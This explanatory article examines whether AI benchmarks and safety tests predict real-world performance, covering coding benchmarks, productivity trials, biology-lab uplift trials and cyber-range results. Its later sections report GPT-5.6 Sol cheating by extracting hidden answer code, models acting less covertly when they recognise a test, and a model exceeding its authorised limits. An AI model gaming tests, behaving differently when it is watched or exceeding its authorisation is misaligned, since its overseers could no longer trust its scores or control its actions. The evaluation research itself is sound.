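The Kelly formula gives the share of a bettor's money to bet so that it would grow fastest if the forecasts were exactly right. Because winnings and losses compound, one badly overconfident forecast can wipe out everything. This happened to two of these models. The third made an enormous gain, but the interval around that gain includes losing almost everything. Someone who knew only one return for each model could conclude that Claude Fable 5 was an excellent forecaster or a hopeless one.

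These simulations assume that the bets don't move prices. To test the method under real conditions, the researchers, one of whom works for the prediction market Kalshi, gave Gemini 3 $200 to bet there for 26 days. It ended with $361, a gain of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. It traded in 129 markets, but more than a quarter of the total profit came from one, on the size of the US oil reserve. The model had noticed that the official figure would be measured before a planned release of oil began to count. That was good reasoning, but one such success is little evidence of how often the model will find another.

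Share trading adds another difficulty, because most shares rise and fall together. An agent that keeps 80% of its money in shares while the market rises by 20% will gain about 16% without any skill. Researchers therefore look for *alpha*, the part of a return that exposure to the market doesn't explain. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) found that the reported advantages of AI investors disappeared in longer tests that included companies that had since failed and hid later information from the agents. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), no agent had a statistically significant alpha in any run, and a simple rule that followed market trends made more money than any of them. A single run covering a full year of trading was not enough to tell most of the models apart.

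## Do AI benchmark scores predict how systems perform in real use?

Most people who choose between AI systems look at benchmark scores. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, a company that wants AI to fix bugs cares how many the system will fix in the company's own code. The company has to choose a system before it can know that, so it uses the benchmark score as a proxy.

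*Construct validity* is whether a test measures the quality it claims to measure, such as reasoning. *Predictive validity* is whether the score predicts a later outcome outside the test, such as the number of faults a system fixes for a customer. A test can have one without the other. A typing test measures typing speed accurately but is a poor predictor of who will write a good novel. An employer might find that a puzzle predicts which applicants stay in the job without knowing what quality the puzzle measures.

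### What benchmark designers check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined, sampled and scored what it set out to measure:

| What the paper does | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the quality it measures | 78% |
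| Gives evidence that the test measures that quality | 53% |
| Compares the test with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. Researchers disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" means. Many designers also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions contain only easy numbers, so a high score wouldn't predict how a model handles larger ones.

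The lack of statistical tests matters because small gaps between models are often due to chance. Suppose one model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly and another answers 365 of a different 500. The second leads by 3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 9 points. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the interval, but evaluators still need to calculate it.

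A test may be good even if the paper describing it contains no evidence of validity. The shares are also approximate, because two experts who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Tests that share a name

Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in roughly the same order, and should agree less with a benchmark of factual knowledge. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested both expectations by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had problems with answer formats, and compared the rankings on the other 48.

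Benchmarks of the same capability agreed with each other, but benchmarks of different capabilities often agreed just as well. A model's rank on a knowledge test predicted its rank on a reasoning test about as well as its rank on another reasoning test did. Safety benchmarks, by contrast, often ranked the models differently even when they shared a label such as "bias", and some pairs were negatively correlated. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, since a concept like bias may cover several separate qualities.

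In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, whether two benchmarks used the same scoring format predicted their agreement about twice as strongly as whether they tested the same concept.

BBQ, a widely used bias test, may mostly measure reasoning. A typical question says that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may reason badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

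In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score. They warned that a developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

The agreement between capability tests doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the largest models tend to be better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 16 because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but the two are hardly related among ten-year-olds.

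### Code that passes and code that people accept

Establishing that benchmark scores predict performance in real use requires comparing them with outcomes from outside the tests, not just with other benchmarks. Most of this evidence comes from programming, where work leaves detailed records.

The best-known programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Epoch AI explains that a model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Automated tests check whether the patch fixes the problem and everything else still works.

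In a real project, a *maintainer* also reads each patch and decides whether to merge it into the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review 296 patches by five AI models without telling them who or what wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, so their judgement is a noisy measure too.

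METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

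METR stresses that this gap is not a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt, while a human developer gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. Still, someone who takes a score of 60% to mean that a model can handle 60% of real problems on its own will expect too much.

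Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, found a similar gap without relying on anyone's opinion. They asked small open models to write tests that detect a known fault in code. A useful test fails on the faulty code, passes once someone fixes the fault, and still fails if someone changes unrelated code instead. A developer can check the first condition immediately, but of the 722 tests that met it, only 208 (29%) also met the other two.

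They then checked whether a second AI model could close this gap by reading the steps the first one had taken. Four of the five models they tried as judges added nothing detectable to what a developer already knew from the visible result and the cost. The fifth and largest added a little, but simple counts, such as how many files the first model had read, provided most of the same information.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

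The automated score can also fail to measure what it was designed to measure. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an article arguing that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures progress among the most advanced models. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, summarises OpenAI's two reasons as badly designed tests and contamination, meaning that models had seen benchmark material in training.

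OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's report on the audit, at least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who failed them all would score only 84%.

Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the two errors don't simply cancel. Suppose 100 of the 500 problems have tests that demand a detail the description never mentions, such as a particular function name. Model A has never seen the benchmark, and model B remembers the original fixes for those 100 problems:

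| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems it can really solve | 80% | 70% |
| Passes on the 400 sound problems | 320 | 280 |
| Passes on the 100 faulty problems | 0 | 100 |
| Benchmark score | 64% | 76% |

The worse programmer scores 12 points higher. As models improve, they solve most of the sound problems, so their ranking depends increasingly on the faulty ones.

Others had found fewer faults. Epoch AI once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. METR's maintainers reviewed some failed patches from 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a good patch in only one. METR and OpenAI can both be right, because METR judged patches that models had written, while OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution and focused on the problems most likely to have them.

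Readers can't tell from a single overall score which benchmark questions are faulty. The 2026 paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators publish every question along with every model's answer, so that other people can find the faulty questions.

### Developers who felt faster

People who buy a programming tool usually want their developers to get more done. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI helps with this in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers described each task before the coin flip, so nobody could make AI look better by splitting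 the AI-allowed tasks into smaller pieces.

| | Estimated effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The measured effect was a slowdown, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. A developer's own impression is an obvious proxy for a tool's usefulness, but here developers thought the tool had sped them up, even after weeks of experience.

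AI models could already solve between 40% and 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown a little less surprising. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, and getting a draft from an AI and checking it takes 30 minutes. A good draft needs another 30 minutes of work, while a bad one has to be discarded and the task done by hand. If half the drafts are good, the average task takes 105 minutes, which saves 12%. If half the drafts pass the tests but only half of those are good enough to use, the average is 127.5 minutes, which is 6% slower than working without AI.

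The trial covered a few very experienced people on large, demanding projects, with tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues say the trial doesn't show that AI is useless elsewhere or that later models would slow down the same people.

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI now cut the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For 47 new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

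METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept that risk.

Suppose a developer has 100 two-hour tasks. AI cuts the time by 75% for 30 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 22.5% overall. If the developer holds back 20 of those 30 from the experiment, the measured saving falls to about 9%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, which were the kind they tended to hold back.

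Time per task was also becoming a poor measure. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Others took on different kinds of work when they had AI, or said that the quality of the finished work differed, for example in how much documentation they wrote. METR calls its estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect. A randomised trial measures a causal effect only for the people and tasks that enter it, and in this trial that selection depended on how useful the tool was.

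### More code than software

Records of what developers produce avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers, and at first sight they show very large effects. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.5 million public *commits* (saved changes to code) credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. It cautions that such counts don't show how much more usable software there is. A developer can save the same work in ten small commits instead of one, or use a tool that writes longer code to do the same thing.

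In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed developers' work through to the finished product. They combined public records for more than 100,000 developers with data on those developers' use of AI tools, and compared adopters with similar developers. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the developer types. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

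The effect shrank as the measure came closer to what users receive. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% increase in coding led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. New apps also became more common in four large app stores, but total usage did not rise. For agents that work alongside the developer, IT Brew reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in *pull requests* (proposed changes for others to review) and 20% in releases. The increase in lines of code was almost 40 times as large as the increase in releases.

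Demirer and colleagues explain this by the parts of the job that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of such a model, where coding and human work count equally:

output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

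(An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3.) If coding rises by 180% and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. Scores on a benchmark that measures only coding could therefore rise a great deal with little effect on finished software, until AI takes over more of the other work too.

The comparison isn't randomised, so developers who were about to start a busy period may have been quicker to adopt the tools. Releases and downloads are also proxies. A release may contain more improvements than it used to. Because people have limited time to use apps, total usage could stay flat while the apps get better. App store data also leaves out software that people write for themselves.

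### Tests scored in money

A pass rate counts a trivial fix and a month's work equally. Some newer tests score AI systems in dollars instead, so that more valuable work counts for more.

For *SWE-Lancer*, Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) collected more than 1,400 freelance software jobs that had paid $1 million in total, ranging from $50 repairs to a $32,000 feature. In some jobs the model had to write code, and in others it had to choose between freelancers' proposals, as a manager had done. On the public half of the test, the best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26% of the coding jobs and 45% of the management jobs, or about 36% of all jobs. The jobs it completed were worth $208,050 of a possible $500,800, or 42%, so weighting the jobs by price raised its score by only about 6 points.

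Harder jobs usually cost more, but a job's price also depends on how urgently the client needed the work and how many freelancers wanted it. A few large jobs can also dominate the total. If a test has 99 jobs worth $100 each and one worth $32,000, a model that completes only the large job gets credit for 76% of the money, while one that completes the other 99 gets credit for 24%. No client actually paid for the model's work, and a client who needed someone to check it would pay less than the original price.

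*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers other kinds of freelance work, such as design, architecture and video. Its 240 projects had cost about $144,000 in total, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total, so they were cheaper than average, which the pass rate alone doesn't show. But six successes are too few for a precise estimate of either figure. The 95% interval for the pass rate runs from about 1% to 5%, and one more success on an expensive project could have doubled the $1,720. Human judgement of the finished work probably does more than the dollar figures to bring this test closer to real use.

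*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of the company Andon Labs, scores an AI agent by how much money it has after running a simulated vending machine business for months. The agent starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Early mistakes carry over into later decisions, as they would in a real business, and the final balance reflects their combined effect, which a pass rate can't easily capture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a human who played once. In its worst run, it finished with $476, less than it started with.

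The balance also depends on simulated customers and suppliers that the designers invented. An agent could do well by finding a price that these customers accept and real ones wouldn't. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a related model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small real shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts and it sold some goods below cost. One shop is little evidence, but testing whether a simulated score predicts real performance requires comparisons of this kind.

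### Revenue as a measure of capability

An AI company's revenue avoids many of these problems. Customers pay after seeing how well a system performs in their own work and how much time they spend checking its output, and a company can't raise its revenue by training on leaked test questions.

But revenue is the number of customers multiplied by how much each one uses and what they pay, and capability is only one influence on each of these. The figures here are made up:

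| | Customers | Tasks per customer | Price per task | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 million | 100 | $10 | $1.0 billion |
| Same model, more salespeople | 3 million | 100 | $10 | $3.0 billion |
| Better model, but rivals match it | 1 million | 200 | $2 | $0.4 billion |

Revenue can triple without any change in the model, and can fall by 60% when the model improves. The second case resembles that of inventions whose benefits went almost entirely to rivals and customers. A company may also sell below cost to attract customers, or keep its most capable model private and earn nothing from it directly.

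Customers can also be mistaken about what they are buying. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had reduced the time they spent on their work by a fifth, when it had increased it by almost as much. An employer who relied on their opinion would have kept paying for the tool. Such mistakes should become rarer as customers compare results over several years, so revenue from long-standing customers who buy more each year is better evidence than revenue from a surge of new ones. Even then, it is evidence that a product is worth its price to somebody, and little evidence of which tasks it can do.

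### Do the links make a chain?

People usually need several steps to get from a benchmark score to a decision. A law firm might reason that a model answers legal questions well, so it is good at legal reasoning, so a research tool built on it will work, so lawyers will catch its few remaining mistakes, so clients will be safe.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for every step isn't enough to justify the conclusion, because the steps may not connect. One study may test a bare model on questions that come with the relevant legal text, while another tests memos that a search tool wrote and lawyers then corrected. Both are about "legal work", but the second study doesn't start from what the first one measured. Reynolds recommends checking whether each study ends with the same system, cases, conditions, outcome and period that the next one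 starts with. He cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of invented information because of how the tools were built. An independent test then found invented information in more than 17% of queries.

A benchmark score can also fail to predict results in use because it counts all mistakes equally, even though some are easier to catch than others. Suppose two legal research tools each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. The first tool's ten mistakes are invented court cases, which lawyers discover when they look them up. The second tool's ten mistakes are subtle misreadings of real cases, and lawyers notice only half of them. The tools have the same score, but five mistakes reach clients from the second and none from the first.

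Benchmark scores may also be uncorrelated with clients' results, even if both correlate with the quality of a tool's drafts. By the earlier rule for three variables, this is possible even when each of those two correlations is 0.7.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) tries to estimate how much of what an evaluator wants to measure is preserved in a benchmark score. If the tasks preserve 70%, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, Caban multiplies these to get at most 42%. The individual losses are real, and one study he cites found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents, including airline bookings where an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. But the true figure could be higher than 42%. If the first two figures are correlations, their combined correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.99. Multiplying gives the expected result only if the errors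 at each step are unrelated, and Caban calls the formula a heuristic.

The main reply is that evaluators can use benchmarks to compare models without knowing exactly what a score means in practice. METR says its results are no reason to stop making these comparisons. A benchmark can overstate every model's ability by 24 points and still rank the models correctly.

METR's own data support this for large differences in scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30 patches that passed the tests and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51, and maintainers accepted many more from the newer model. Claude Opus 4 had 60, but acceptance barely improved because many of the additional passing patches were badly written. GPT-5 had 61, but METR rated its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

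Even without such problems, range restriction would make small differences in benchmark scores unreliable. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.9 with real usefulness across all models. The higher-scoring of two models is then the better one 86% of the time. But buyers usually choose among the leading models. If the spread of scores among those is only a quarter of the spread across all models, the correlation among them falls to 0.46, and the higher-scoring model is the better one 65% of the time.

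Rankings may also change with the kind of work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) tested 35 model configurations on office tasks such as searching files and querying databases. It reports that rankings on standard benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and that newer models did not always beat older ones from the same family. Roig's employer created the test and has an interest in showing that other benchmarks are inadequate. The test is also a benchmark itself rather than a measure of real use.

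A buyer can use public scores to rule out clearly weaker models, then try the remaining few on a random sample of its own work. Reynolds points out that a study like this may replace the benchmark evidence rather than add to it. If a law firm has measured how many mistakes reach its clients after its lawyers have checked the tool's work, it no longer needs the model's exam results to estimate that number. It would have to measure again when the supplier changes the model.

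## Can a safety test stand in for how an AI system behaves once released?

A law firm can find out within weeks how many mistakes a research tool lets through. But a company deciding whether to release an advanced AI model often has to rely on tests instead of waiting for outcomes, because some of the outcomes it most wants to prevent, such as a beginner using the model to build a biological weapon, may never have happened.

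If a harm is rare, even a long run of good test results is weak evidence of safety. If a model's true rate of bad behaviour is p, the chance that it behaves well in all of n independent test conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 conversations with no bad behaviour, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a product with ten million conversations a day would have 10,000 bad ones daily. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests with no bad behaviour, all similar to real use.

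Past models don't help much either, because only a few companies make the most advanced models and each usually builds on its own earlier work. Reynolds warns that shared data or model lineage can make evidence look independent when it isn't. Suppose an evaluator has records for ten past models, and the prediction errors for any two have a correlation of 0.5. The average over the ten is then only as informative as an average over about 1.8 unrelated models (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

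Developers also design each new model to outperform the previous ones. Even if test scores had tracked harm closely in the past, the new model would be outside the range where anyone had checked, so evaluators would again have to assume that it was comparable to earlier models.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A *capability test* measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed, for example at breaking into a computer network. A *tendency test* measures what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave, for example whether it hides its own mistakes.

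A single success can show that a model has a capability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since a better prompt, more computing time or better tools might have led to a success. To forecast harm from a capability test, an evaluator also needs to know how much the missing parts of the real task, such as laboratory skill or a company's security staff, would matter. The best evidence comes from a trial in which people use the model under realistic conditions.

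One good or bad answer is little evidence of how often a model behaves well. To predict how it will behave in use, an evaluator needs to test it in many situations like those it will face, and to know that it behaves the same way when it suspects it is being tested. Checking the prediction then requires a record of what the model did after release.

METR (2026) focused on capability when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, but expects alignment, which includes a model's tendencies, to become more important. A model that can't do serious damage is fairly safe whatever it tends to do. Once a model can do serious damage, the case for releasing it has to rest on its safeguards and its tendencies, which are harder to test than its capability.

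### From biology questions to the laboratory

Companies used biology benchmarks to help rule out danger when AI models did worse than experts, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who helped run a trial of whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. In early 2025, the researcher writes, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialties. Once models overtook the experts, the benchmarks could no longer rule out danger, but a high score didn't show that a beginner could use the knowledge.

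*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Three of these formed a core sequence that models how someone might produce a virus from its genetic code, though participants worked with a harmless substitute. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other half had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

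| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, designers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, outside forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence, result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

People with AI completed the core sequence 0.79 times as often as those without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The designers had assumed that AI would multiply success by about 2.1, which is also within the interval. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

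The result is more informative about the absolute difference. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7, which excludes the 22-point gain assumed in the study's design. So these models didn't enable a large share of beginners to finish the sequence in eight weeks, but they might have doubled the small number who did. For a danger that needs only one person to succeed, that doubling could matter more than the absolute difference.

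There were also signs of a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group got through. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

AI helped beginners much more clearly on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than beginners who used them. The two studies measured different things, but an evaluator who used the fourfold gain to predict the result of the 2025 laboratory trial would have been badly wrong.

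One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Another is that many participants used the wrong materials or method, which *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found by reanalysing notebooks and conversations for one task, joining pieces of DNA. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, but many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded (21%), which suggested that most had failed at the bench. Of the 29 who used both the right pieces and the right method, 12 succeeded (41%).

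If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The trial is therefore a poor basis for concluding that later models are safe, and Hong and colleagues themselves say it may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst case. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and users.

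Even a perfect laboratory trial would be a proxy for the outcome that matters. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the steps separately. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made success five times as likely. Nobody can yet check that estimate against outcomes.

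Evidence from real laboratories is also scarce. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare, often with ten or fewer participants. One of the few others, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), recruited staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of laboratory work. Yet in December 2025 the British government announced, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. That may be true of particular tasks, but the larger trial gives little support to the general claim.

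### Networks without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

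AISI said the network lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once inside, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

A month later, a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first to solve another simulated network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warned that later versions of one model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates. So a test result may be out of date by release day even if the model's name is the same.

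In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it was able to finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

This answered part of the objection to the earlier tests, but important differences from real networks remained. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into.

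Some conditions made the models look weaker than they are. AISI noted that larger budgets, better tools or human guidance could improve the results, and called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That floor applies to what the models can do in a network like this one, not to the damage they would cause, because an attacker would also have to get past the safeguards and the victim's security team.

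Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy, but they all come from a single network, just as a drug trial with a thousand patients gives only one treatment effect. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. So a hospital with old, unpatched computers can learn more from the test than a bank with a good security team.

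### One model, three scores

METR's main measure of capability is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

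| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the five tasks it cheated on gives three out of five, or 60%, but from half as many tasks. Long tasks were already scarce. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more.

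Whether cheating counts as success also changes how GPT-5.6 compares with other models. Under the usual rule, which doesn't count it as success, GPT-5.6 is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating does count, it appears far ahead of both.

Neither rule is obviously right. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest programming work should count cheating as failure. But finding a hidden answer can take skill, which someone worried about a model escaping its controls would want to count. The cheating is also evidence about the model's tendencies.

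METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged from other OpenAI benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may be right, but it depends on the new model fitting the pattern of earlier ones, so the same reasoning would be least reliable for a model that suddenly breaks the trend.

### When a model recognises the test

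Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

A model can also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often reasoned about being tested and was less likely to act covertly when it did, so the researchers could not rule out that recognising the tests explained part of the fall.

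An invented example shows how much test recognition can distort a safety score. Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of the cases they classify as real use and in none of those they classify as tests. Neither model classifies real use as a test.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests it recognises | 50% | 98% |
| Misbehaviour in tests | 5% | 0.2% |
| Misbehaviour in real use | 10% | 10% |

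The newer model looks 25 times as safe in the tests but behaves no better in use. More tests of the same kind would only make the 0.2% estimate more precise. Training a model until it passes the tests could also make it look safer without improving its behaviour in use, since the developer would be rewarding it for recognising tests as well as for behaving well.

METR doesn't report how often GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that it was being tested, but it observed substantial reasoning about the test environment. It found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR says it could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator couldn't tell from a lower rate alone whether a model was misbehaving less or hiding it better. METR thinks that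 finding out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in ordinary tests before release.

Earlier, in December 2025, AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. That finding is more reassuring about what the models did in controlled experiments than about what they would do elsewhere.

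### What developers did with the results

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

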